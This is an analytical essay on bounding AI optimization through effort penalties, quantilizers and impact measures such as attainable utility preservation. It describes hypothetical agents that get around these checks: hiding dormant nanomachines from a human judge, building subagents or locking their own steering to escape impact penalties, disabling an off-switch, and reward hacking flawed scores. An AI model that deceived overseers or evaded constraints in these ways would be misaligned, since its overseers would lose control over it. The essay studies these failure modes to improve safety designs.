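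Since her proposal already included a human judge, the judge could also decide whether the world was acceptable, meaning not significantly worse or in greater danger than at the start. The time penalty doesn't need this condition, but she recommended it because she thought the penalty mainly keeps an agent from exploiting flaws in U too hard and does little about side effects that nobody has tried to specify.

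The table applies the full formula to the widget, again with invented numbers and with λ set to 0.01 per day. "Approval" is the chance that the judge would find the AI switched off and the world acceptable.

| Plan | Days | Chance of a widget | U − λT | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the parts | 21 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.76 |
| Threaten the world | 3 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
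| Nanomachines, spreading at T | 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Nanomachines, dormant at T | 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

With the time penalty alone, ordering the parts scores worst of all the ways to get a widget. Adding the judge's approval puts it well ahead of the threats and the spreading nanomachines, which now score below switching off at once. So nearly all of the safety comes from the judge, while the time penalty favored the threats and nanomachines.

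The dormant nanomachines strategy works because the judge looks at the world at T and misses what is about to happen. The commenter who invented the widget gave a similar example without machines. The AI could alter physics data so that physicists later ran an experiment they believed was safe, and it destroyed the universe. The AI would be off by then and would have left no subagent behind. The commenter concluded that building a subagent is a special case of having unwanted influence.

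Armstrong, who had discussed the idea with Linsefors, thought it worked well as an extra precaution alongside some other limit on impact. His general criticism of such schemes was that an agent can create a subagent and then turn itself off. This loophole works if U rewards the agent for how the future is expected to turn out. Having a powerful subagent at T is then worth nearly as much as having finished the job, so the agent builds one, picks a very small T and stops.

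He suggested rewarding only what the agent has achieved by T. A job that a helper has not finished by then earns no reward, and the agent has no incentive to continue past T. The designers could even include stopping at T in the definition of the reward.

A time penalty seems to remove the motive for leaving a helper behind to finish the job. But it doesn't stop the agent from using nanomachines that finish the widget on the second day, and it doesn't reward the agent for clearing them up afterwards. Armstrong also hoped that an agent short of time would find it easier to be honest with the judge than to work out a deception. Whether it would depends on the plan. In the table's example, the agent would have to be able to make its machines lie dormant within two days.

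### Charging for a region of space and time

Linsefors also listed a problem from physics. General relativity has no single "now" across the universe, so "the state of the world at time T" isn't well defined. Armstrong didn't think this was serious, because designers could use a clock at rest with the AI when it starts. No journey would give the AI more time on its own clock than had passed on that one. If designers were worried about wormholes, they could use whichever of the two clocks showed less time.

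Another commenter proposed a more ambitious change, in which the agent would choose a region of space and time that includes its starting point. U would depend only on what is inside the region, and the penalty would be λ times the region's size. The size could be the region's volume or the total computation inside it, though computation is hard to define and might leave out things that matter. The commenter suggested that boundary area might work better than volume because it would discourage gerrymandering. A region made of long, thin threads can reach almost anywhere while enclosing very little volume, but its boundary area is large.

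A penalty on space as well as time should penalize a plan that involves the whole planet more than one that involves a workshop, but whether it does depends on what the penalized region has to contain. If the region only has to contain the AI and the finished widget, the agent can draw a small region and threaten factories outside it. If it has to contain everything the plan uses, buying a part from another continent requires an enormous region, while nanomachines that build the widget on the workbench require a tiny one, at least until T. Under either definition, there is no penalty for what the nanomachines do after T.

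### Energy spent and energy released

A penalty on energy doesn't reward haste, and often rewards going slowly. But an agent can release far more energy than it spends. Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022) describes a 1983 demonstration in which the physicist Lorne Whitehead lined up 13 dominoes, each about one and a half times as large as the one before. He nudged the smallest, which was less than a centimeter high, with a piece of cotton.

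- Energy Whitehead spent on the nudge: 0.024 microjoules
- Energy the dominoes released: 51 joules

The ratio is about two billion to one. The energy stored in an upright domino grows with the fourth power of its size, so each domino in the row releases about five times as much as the one before it. Larger steps are possible in principle, up to about a doubling in height for an idealized row, according to calculations in *Domino Magnification* (van Leeuwen, 2013) reported in Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower?* The same article quotes another demonstrator as saying that a 29th domino would be as tall as the Empire State Building. By the fourth-power rule, that domino would release roughly ten trillion joules from the same 0.024-microjoule nudge.

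The energy released by falling dominoes was stored when somebody stood each one on end, as Physics World explains. If the agent sets up the dominoes itself, a penalty on the energy it spends includes the lifting. If it finds them already standing, the penalty covers only the nudge. Many other things already store energy that a small action can release, including Maxwell's balanced rock, dry forests and loaded missiles.

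If λ is 0.001 per joule, penalizing the energy the agent spends lowers its score for toppling the 13 dominoes by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, while penalizing the energy released lowers it by 0.051. For 29 dominoes, the penalty on released energy is about ten billion, so no agent with a bounded U would topple them. Penalizing released energy would therefore deter agents from starting avalanches and fires.

Charging for energy wouldn't deter harm that releases hardly any energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing a terabyte of irreplaceable records could therefore take as little as 0.023 microjoules, about the same as Whitehead's nudge. Real disks use much more, but still too little for the charge to deter an agent.

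A fixed energy penalty allows more thinking as chips become more efficient, so a λ that made an agent think briefly on today's chips would hardly restrain it on far more efficient ones. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (Tkachenko, 2025) puts the energy use of digital processors at about 10⁻¹¹ joules per arithmetic operation, and the minimum from a simple application of Landauer's principle at about 10⁻¹⁹. That leaves room for a hundred-million-fold improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a lower estimate of about a millionfold, though reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow more.

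Charging for energy also requires deciding whose energy counts. *Bits per Joule*, which proposes ways to measure how efficiently a system turns energy into intelligence, distinguishes the energy consumed inside an accounting boundary from the heat that physics requires a computation to give off. Relating the two requires explicit conventions. Choosing the boundary for an effort penalty again raises the question of which helpers to include.

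### Would negentropy make the agent truly bounded?

A commenter on Kinniment's post claimed that an agent would be "genuinely bounded" if designers charged it for negentropy instead of computing time or energy. Negentropy is usable order. Tkachenko defines it as

J = (Smax − S)/(kB ln 2)

where S is the entropy of a system together with its surroundings, Smax is the highest entropy they could reach, and kB is Boltzmann's constant. The result is in bits. When J is zero the system has completely run down, and nobody can get anything more out of it.

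Negentropy would be better to charge for than energy because almost everything an agent could do requires it and, unlike energy, it gets used up. Earth sends nearly all the energy it receives from the Sun back into space, but each photon of sunlight leaves as about 23 weaker ones, and this loss of order, or negentropy, drives life and industry. A joule also supports about a hundred times more computing in deep space than at room temperature, so an agent could get around a charge for energy by moving somewhere cold. Moving wouldn't get it around a charge per bit of negentropy.

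Whether the commenter is right depends on whose negentropy use the penalty counts. If it counts only the agent's own use, the penalty for the dominoes is as small as before, and even the agent's thinking is barely limited. One kilowatt-hour, a modest allowance for a physical errand, is equivalent to about 10²⁷ bits at room temperature. Tkachenko thinks the brain's computing power is between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ bits per second. At the middle of that range, 10¹⁷, a computer working at the physical limit of efficiency could do about 400 years of human thinking on one kilowatt-hour.

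Reversible computing loosens the limit further. A robot could explore a maze to find food, record every turning, and then undo each measurement on its way back. In principle, the search need not use up any negentropy. It does use some if the robot keeps a record of where the food was, or if the walls have moved and it can no longer undo what it recorded. In a changing world the amount could be substantial, but it depends on how much the robot has to observe and remember, not on how hard it searches for a plan.

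Suppose the penalty covers all the negentropy that anything uses up because of the agent's action, compared with the null action. This comes close to what the commenter wanted, because a fire, a firm and a self-copying machine all use negentropy, and nobody has to decide which of them is an agent. The usual ceiling then limits the total physical consumption that the agent expects to cause.

However, sunlight leaves a large gap. The light that Earth's surface absorbs carries about 5 × 10³⁷ bits of negentropy per second, by Tkachenko's estimate, while human technology uses about 10³⁴. Most of this light warms the ground, which uses up its negentropy without doing anything useful. Self-copying machines that covered a desert the size of the Sahara and ran on this light would also turn it into heat. Total negentropy consumption would be nearly the same as under the null action, so the agent would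 incur almost no penalty, even though the machines could use dozens of times as much as all human technology. To penalize this use, designers would have to count sunlight that does work for somebody differently from sunlight that warms sand, which would again require deciding what counts as somebody.

### Where effort turns into impact

*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a limit of this kind for Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disruptive. The predicted rate of entropy production in the local region must stay within some margin of what it would be if the AI did nothing. The post conjectures that useful work needs a much smaller margin than an existential disaster does.

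A margin in both directions also limits decreases, which a penalty on increases alone would miss. If everyone on Earth died, human technology would stop, and entropy production would change noticeably. But the region would have to include the whole Earth, and the prediction would have to run far enough ahead, since a slow plague might have no measurable effect for weeks. The conjecture is also doubtful for tasks in heavy industry, because a steelworks uses far more energy than a laboratory that could make the plague.

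A reply to the post treated the proposal as another impact measure, which seems correct. A penalty measures effort if one can calculate it from what the agent put in alone. Whitehead's nudge took 0.024 microjoules whether or not a second domino stood behind the first. A penalty that depends on how many dominoes are standing there, and on whether they would have fallen anyway, measures impact. The agent or its designers must then predict the consequences of each plan and compare them with a baseline. The reply raised the standard objection that chaotic systems make such comparisons unreliable, and the post's author answered that a reasonably accurate approximation would be enough.

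Crossing that line may well be worthwhile, because people were originally worried about consequences. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner gives the permanent loss of usable energy as one reason why turning the planet into paperclips has a higher impact than making one paperclip. But physical consumption can be a very poor guide to the other reasons. *Low impact* considers an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant without releasing radioactivity. The requested shutdown of a large reactor would cut its heat output by about three billion watts, and a leak that made the surrounding towns uninhabitable would hardly change the total.

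## Could the agent be charged for how strongly it steers the outcome?

Designers used effort as a stand-in for optimization, which they would rather have measured directly. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had suggested a way to do so without considering effort.

### Optimization power in bits

List every way things could turn out and rank the list by the agent's preferences. Then find the share of the list that is at least as good as what the agent achieved:

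bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best half takes 1 bit, and one in the best quarter takes 2. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Outcomes that are more likely when nobody is optimizing count for a larger share of the list.

One commenter complained that the measure leaves out how many trials an optimizer needs. This omission is an advantage for a designer worried about agents that copy themselves, because the penalty is no smaller when a plan is easy.

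The problem is that the broom's own preferences rank the outcomes. Suppose the workshop could end up in 1,024 equally likely states, and the cauldron is full in 64 of them. The floor is dry in 32 of those 64 and under water in the other 32. The broom's U is 1 in all 64, so reaching any of them takes log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits of steering, whether or not the floor is flooded.

Raising λ doesn't help. An outcome's bits depend only on its rank, and its rank depends only on U, so U minus λ times the bits is also a function of U alone. Such a penalty could make a paperclip maker settle for a thousand paperclips, but the agent would score every way of getting them the same, as a satisficer does.

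Yudkowsky also considered rating a plan by how unlikely a random plan would be to have expected utility as high. In the paperclip example, the self-copier is less likely to succeed than the ordinary plan, so it would receive a smaller penalty.

The number of bits also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to either setting takes one bit.

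*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to measure how much better an outcome is, not only its rank. One version measures utility from the worst possible outcome upwards, then calculates what fraction of the expected utility the world would have had anyway comes from outcomes at least this good. But adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome. Even a repaired version would count only what the agent values, so it would ignore the wet floor in the broom example.

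### Does steering fade with distance?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proved that bits of optimization can be lost over a distance but not gained. This sounds like the premise needed to show that small actions have small effects.

Wentworth's bits don't involve preferences. They compare the probabilities of events when the agent is at work with their probabilities in some reference case without it. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots, and somebody tips the box so that it must be in one of 4, that takes 2 bits. In general, the number of bits is the average of

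log₂(probability with the agent / reference probability)

with each possibility weighted by its probability with the agent. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The proof takes two steps. Let A be the agent's action and O a later outcome. We can compute the divergence for the pair in two ways.

- Starting from A, it equals the bits in A plus whatever divergence remains in O once A is known. Nothing remains, because the world responds to a given action in the same way whoever chose it.
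- Starting from O, it equals the bits in O plus a remainder that can't be negative.

So the bits in O can't exceed the bits in A. The theorem assumes that the rest of the world follows the same rules with or without the agent, and that all of the agent's influence passes through A. Both assumptions are reasonable if A includes everything the agent outputs.

If an outcome had probability p in the reference case, making it certain takes −log₂ p bits, so an action with b bits can't guarantee anything whose reference probability was below 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose the agent has a panel of 1,024 buttons, and the reference case is pressing one at random. Choosing a particular button takes 10 bits. If that button starts a self-copier, random pressing would start it once in 1,024 tries on average, but the agent can start it every time without violating the theorem. The theorem limits how selective an action can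 be, but a very selective action may have tiny or enormous effects.

Penalizing the number of bits in an action would even favor short, powerful actions. If the reference is random typing on a keyboard with 95 characters, a 20-character command takes about 131 bits, while a harmless one-page letter of 2,000 characters takes about 13,000.

A command that starts a maximizer is no exception, because the maximizer is part of the world, which responds the same way to a given action. Choosing the maximizer's goal would take more bits, such as 10 to pick one of 1,024 equally likely goals. But an agent that needs only 1,000 paperclips doesn't have to control what the maximizer does afterwards.

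The measure of steering also depends on the reference case. If the reference is the null action, every other action has a reference probability of zero and takes infinitely many bits, so the theorem rules out nothing. With random typing as the reference, any sensible sentence looks extremely unlikely. A more useful reference would be what a reasonable person might do in the agent's place.

### Quantilizers

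In 2015, Jessica Taylor designed an agent called a quantilizer around such a reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that designers first choose a distribution of ordinary actions, for example by weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random. It imitates humans when q is 1 and approaches a maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

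The formal version in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the guarantee easy to derive. Call an action's ordinary probability D(a) and the probability that the quantilizer takes it Q(a). Actions below the cut have a Q of zero. The ordinary probabilities of the rest add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cut gets a little less.) Therefore

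Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action

A 10% quantilizer does at most 10 times the ordinary harm on average, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what h is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility, because a quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

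Carey found that the guarantee breaks down if the unmeasured part of an action's value can be good or bad without limit. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half have hidden harms worth 1,000. These cancel out, so on average people seem to do no harm. But if the harmful half scores higher on U, a 50% quantilizer picks only harmful actions.

### One action in a million

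Suppose starting a self-copier has an ordinary probability of one in a million. The table gives the highest chance that a quantilizer does this in a single decision, and at least once in 1,000 independent decisions.

| q | One decision | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

This calculation doesn't include the effort that the self-copier takes. An agent with an effort penalty started the self-copier every time because it took so little effort. A quantilizer may rank the same plan first but will almost always do something else. An agent that stops searching early was similarly likely to do something else, but only if it didn't consider extreme plans first. A quantilizer doesn't need that condition because it is designed to pick at random.

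Still, 9.5% is not a comfortable number, and an agent that works around the clock would get through 1,000 decisions quickly.

The problem is worse when decisions build on each other. An extreme plan might have 20 steps, each of which an ordinary person would take one time in ten, so that person would complete the whole plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans with q at 1% carries it out with probability at most 10⁻¹⁸. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, it may carry out the plan every time, because the step the plan needs makes up 10% of ordinary behavior and the top 1% can lie entirely within that 10%. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

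### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

Maximizing can be a good way to satisfice, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer has to spread its choice over a range of good actions, while a maximizer would settle on one.

According to Arbital, a quantilizer acts as if an adversary could turn any outcome that would otherwise be very improbable into a terrible one. Steering towards a single excellent outcome would give the adversary an easy target. For the same reason, a quantilizer isn't indifferent to whether it rewrites itself as a maximizer or builds a stronger optimizer.

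The protection is only as good as the ordinary distribution, though. If people almost never build unrestrained maximizers, the agent will rarely build one either. But suppose the distribution comes from software engineers, and one action in 1,000 is to start a capable helper with a loosely worded goal. A 1% quantilizer might then start such a helper in one decision out of ten. Doing so once is enough to defeat the protection, because the helper doesn't inherit the cap.

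### Ordinary actions can be dangerous or useless

Taylor and colleagues considered the choice of distribution the main problem. A random action from the distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

It is easy to make an agent safe without making it useful. Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that maintains the software behind an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly ever cause a blackout, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. For the same reason, the top 1% of its random actions would be worthless.

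Human behavior is a more capable starting point, but the cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If one plan in a million cures a disease, a 1% quantilizer finds a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. Setting q at one in a million would let it find the cure every time, but would also let it choose a one-in-a-million catastrophe every time. Arbital raises a similar worry that, in the long run, a quantilizer might deliberately fall short of good outcomes that are currently very improbable.

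Some catastrophic actions are common. Programmers delete files every day, and the command that wipes out a company's only copy of its records can be the same one that clears a temporary folder. If people in the agent's situation type that command once in 100 decisions, a 1% quantilizer could type it every time. A distribution of what *careful* people do in exactly that situation would give the command a much lower probability, but designers would then need to know how careful people behave in situations that may never have come up.

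The guarantee also allows a quantilizer to cause careless damage more often than people do. If one ordinary action in 10,000 destroys something important, people may tolerate this because they act slowly and clean up afterwards. A 1% quantilizer could do the same damage once in 100 actions.

### How small can q be?

A smaller q improves the score but weakens the guarantee, and past some point it can also make the results worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a program can give three answers to a prompt. Two are ordinary answers that people would rate 0.9 and 0.6, each with a probability of 49%. The third is a "hack" that people would rate 0.4, with a probability of 2%. A flawed automatic score ranks the hack first at 0.64, the best answer second at 0.62, and the other ordinary answer last.

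The paper uses the example to show what hard optimization does. The same numbers show what a quantilizer would do:

| q | Chance of the hack | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection helps a lot because it removes the weaker ordinary answer. But by the time selection reaches 5%, the program would do better not to select at all.

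*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes more generally when this happens. It treats the measured score as the true goal plus an error, and considers selecting from ever smaller top fractions. Stricter selection keeps helping if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but if extreme errors are more common, the true goal can eventually fall. Designers seldom know which case they are in, which is a reason to keep q fairly large.

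Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One was a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the flawed score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better than that agent on the real goal. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in a task with a hopping robot, with q at 1%. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

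### Relatives of the quantilizer

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem. But sampling N answers from a language model and keeping the best one comes close to quantilizing. This method can pick an answer a only if a is among the N samples. The probability of that is at most N × D(a), where the ordinary distribution D is the model's own distribution over answers. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer.

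*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies how to reduce reward hacking in this kind of selection by scoring answers pessimistically. It also shows that if the true quality of the answers follows a bell curve, no rule for selecting one of N answers can average more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the best possible average gain from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9, while the cap on harm rises from 100 times the ordinary level to 10,000 times. Stopping at 100 therefore loses fairly little quality on tasks like these.

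*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method with a similar cap built in. The method scores each answer by its percentile among a reference model's answers, and a setting called β controls how far training may move the model. Actual training only approximates the ideal trained model, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the answer's percentile written as a number from 0 to 1. These factors must average 1, so the largest is about 1/β. No answer therefore becomes more than about 10 times as likely when β is 0.1, or 100 times when β is 0.01. The ideal model raises the probability only of answers in the reference model's top 23% in the first case, and the top 5% in the second.

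More commonly, developers keep a model close to its pretrained version by penalizing the KL divergence between them. Marklund and colleagues used such a penalty to prove that the right amount of restraint helps. KL divergence is an average over actions, however, and limiting it protects against rare disasters much less than capping how far each action's probability can rise. A 1% quantilizer never raises an action's probability by more than a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. An agent that only has to keep its average to 6.6 bits could take a one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time and behave normally otherwise.

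Google DeepMind considered limited optimization in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and decided against it. The company accepted the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization to discover than the desired behavior does. But it expected a significant loss of performance, because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part, and it didn't think the method would be worth that loss. The bell-curve calculation suggests that the loss would be small where ordinary attempts often come close to success, but severe for problems that almost no ordinary attempt would solve, which are the ones for which people most want a very capable agent.

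## Would adding an impact penalty solve the problem?

People object to the self-copier because it eats every piece of metal it can find, and not because of how much effort it takes. The natural response is to charge the agent for that too. Its score becomes

U − λC − μI

where I is the plan's impact and μ (mu) is the price of impact. Suppose I runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the loss of everything, and that the ordinary way of making 1,000 paperclips has an impact of 0.01 and the self-copier an impact of 0.9. With λ at 0.01 and no impact penalty, the self-copier won by 0.96 to 0.77. With μ at 0.25 it loses, by 0.735 to about 0.768, although starting it takes as little effort as before.

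### Attainable utility preservation

The figures for I are invented, and a real agent would need a way to calculate them. The best-known method is Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve *other* goals. AUP counts a loss of ability as impact, such as when an agent covers the planet in machines and can do very little else afterwards. It also counts a gain, such as when an agent seizes a power grid and can do much more than before.

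Turner and colleagues give the agent a list of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The impact of a is

I(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(null action)| / Σ Qᵢ(null action)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could score 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. After some action, it could score 0.3 and 0.5. The scores change by 0.3 and 0.1, so the impact is 0.4.

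The penalty covers increases in a robot's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If people are about to switch a robot off, hiding in the factory makes it better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Designers don't have to know which auxiliary goals matter. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner. In the larger worlds of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. In a podcast interview, Turner told Filan (2021) that he couldn't formally explain this when he wrote the original paper. His intuition was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, since an agent that dies can't achieve any of them.

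### Compared with what?

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. They also considered comparing the world with its starting state, but that would penalize the agent for the movement of a clock's hands. Another alternative, the inaction baseline, compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted, but this gives the agent an incentive to undo good work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

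The stepwise baseline has a serious weakness against unbounded processes. Once the self-copier is running, the baseline includes its spread, because that is what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent is therefore not penalized for letting it spread and may be penalized for switching it off. Filan raised a milder case with Turner, from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes it, but closing it now counts as a change. Turner didn't yet know how to fix this without losing the benefits of the stepwise baseline.

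So the whole penalty has to come from the turn when the agent starts the machine. But the agent could still stop the machine on the next turn, and its ability to pursue other goals has hardly changed.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be, using an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every turn the agent stays on. At the discount rate they used in most of their experiments, disabling the switch raises the value of that goal from almost nothing to 250. Comparing acting with waiting just one turn ahead shows a difference of only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next turn. Their remedy is a rollout, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it acted and then waited for several turns, and compares that with waiting all along. For a self-copier, the wait would have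 to be long enough for the machines to get out of control.

### Armstrong's gridworld

A long enough rollout should detect a machine that simply grows. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong looked at a harder case, in which the agent designs a machine to keep the penalty low. His example, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, takes place on a grid. A robot earns a reward when it or any other robot reaches a blue button in the east, and the reward shrinks with each turn of delay. Three parts lie beside the robot, which can assemble them into a helper with the same abilities as itself.

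The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button that is eight moves from its starting position. If each turn of delay shrinks a reward by 10%, the robot's ability to achieve this goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A step towards the red button raises that to 0.48, so the step has an impact of about 0.05. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so the robot has to take a long, winding detour to avoid the penalty.

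Under the stepwise baseline, it can do better by building the helper:

1. The robot assembles the helper without its legs. The fastest way to the red button is still to walk there, and the walk is the same length whether the robot spent this turn building or doing nothing. The impact is zero.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases, which means following whatever plan the robot has given it. The walk is still the same length, so the impact is zero again.
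3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The robot could still set off for the red button, and the helper is standing still and can't interfere. The impact is zero.
4. From then on the robot does nothing. Because the penalty compares what the robot did with doing nothing, it stays at zero for good, whatever the helper does.

Two turns later the helper is free of the penalty altogether.

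If the red button is far away, a two-turn wait might not be enough, because the helper could still get in the way or arrive first. Armstrong's general version therefore makes the instruction conditional. If the robot heads for the red button, the helper helps or hinders it just enough to keep the robot's prospects unchanged. Once the robot clearly isn't heading there, the helper can act freely. The robot never heads for the button, so the restriction never applies.

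A rollout helps only if it assumes that the robot does nothing. The robot also does nothing in reality after building the helper, so the helper can't behave well only in the rollout. If the rollout assumes any other behavior, the robot can tell the helper to be careful only when the helper sees the robot behaving that way.

Armstrong's earlier post, *Appendix*, has a version with more at stake than reaching a button. The corridor is lined with alcoves, and a robot that enters one gains the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty works on a lone robot, which zigzags along the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest alcove. But if the robot can build a helper, the helper can walk straight into an alcove and teleport to the blue button. The robot prefers this whenever building the helper is at least three turns quicker than walking.

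### Where the penalty still holds

The inaction baseline does better because the robot can't reset the comparison by standing still. The comparison is always with the original distance of eight moves from the red button.

If the penalty covers only *gains* in power, the robot has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, but it can send a helper through the short corridor. The penalty measures what the robot could do if it tried to press the red button, and the robot is still eight moves away. This works only if the robot can't redirect the helper, because otherwise it could get the button pressed by shouting an order.

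The helper is still somewhat constrained, though. Suppose the red button blocks the corridor, so the helper has to step on it. The robot could then achieve the red goal just by waiting, so its measured power rises as the helper approaches. Armstrong describes the result as a weakening of the rule from "don't have the power to press the button" to "don't press the button".

A penalty on *losses* of power works. If the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button. Its ability to do so drops from 0.43 to zero, and it incurs a penalty for the difference. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys orders, but then it hasn't lost any power.

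Armstrong's overall results for impact penalties, once the agent has managed to build a helper, were as follows:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own power | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own power | Fails | Mostly fails |

AUP penalizes both losses and gains in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, so the agent has to avoid both. Armstrong thought that this was often possible. If the auxiliary goal were to hold a lot of cash, he could spend his cash but keep a bank card that let him withdraw more at any time. A long list of auxiliary goals would make such a balance harder to find, but the agent doesn't need a perfect one, since it gains from any helper that reduces the penalty.

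He considered the results worse for AUP than for Krakovna's relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach. AUP was supposed to keep the agent from becoming too powerful, and that protection mostly fails.

### Escaping without a helper

According to Armstrong's post, the more general problem is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. If the robot can lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking, it can go down the short corridor itself. It passes the red button, but its power to press the button never rises, because it can no longer turn towards it.

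So even a perfect definition of a subagent would not make the penalty work. The restrictions also need not interfere with the agent's goal. For example, a robot with locked steering can still reach the blue button if it is straight ahead.

### Turner's reply

Commenting on *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in measuring impact. Later in February 2020, he proposed closing the gap by having the penalty measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, R, instead of a list of other goals. He reasoned that agents usually gain power to achieve their own goals.

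An agent can become much better at pursuing R without changing its measured ability to press a red button, but a penalty that measures its ability to pursue R would detect the gain. A gain in its ability to score well on R minus the penalty can't stay hidden either, because that score can never exceed R alone. A helper that kept this penalty at zero would have to hold the agent back from pursuing R, so the agent would have no obvious reason to build it.

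Turner then revised the penalty so that it ignores immediate reward, counts only increases in the agent's ability, and grows when the agent would lose little by waiting a turn. In a small test world, an agent with the original AUP penalty disabled its off-switch whenever the weight on the penalty was 1 or less. With the new penalty, it did so only at weights of 0.125 or less.

This prevents the original gridworld trick, which relied on a difference between the goal the penalty measured and the goal the robot pursued. But Armstrong found another way around the penalty. Suppose building a helper takes ten turns. The robot programs the helper so that, if it is finished on time, it holds the robot back for one turn and then pursues R without limit. If it is finished a turn late, it starts pursuing R immediately. The helper starts pursuing R at the same moment in both cases, so at each stage the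 robot's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses, and there is no increase to penalize. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever, which has no penalty either.

Turner added this objection to his own post and basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis. He didn't think the objection doomed the approach, because earlier objections that people had called fatal turned out to be problems with particular design choices.

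Krakovna raised a different objection, that the new penalty couldn't prevent side effects. Turner agreed that the penalty was wrong for ordinary side effects, but he was trying to deal with power-seeking by very capable systems. Krakovna answered that such a system could cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Suppose an AI's job is to design new viruses in a laboratory, and a virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Turner's new penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which helps the AI design viruses, but not to causing the pandemic, which doesn't.

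For extreme strategies that take little effort, Krakovna's objection seems the more damaging of the two. A self-copier that stops after 1,000 paperclips and one that never stops get the same penalty, because an agent whose U is already 1 gains no further ability from the extra machines. With the random auxiliary goals that Turner gave up, the penalties might at least have differed.

### What a penalty in training does

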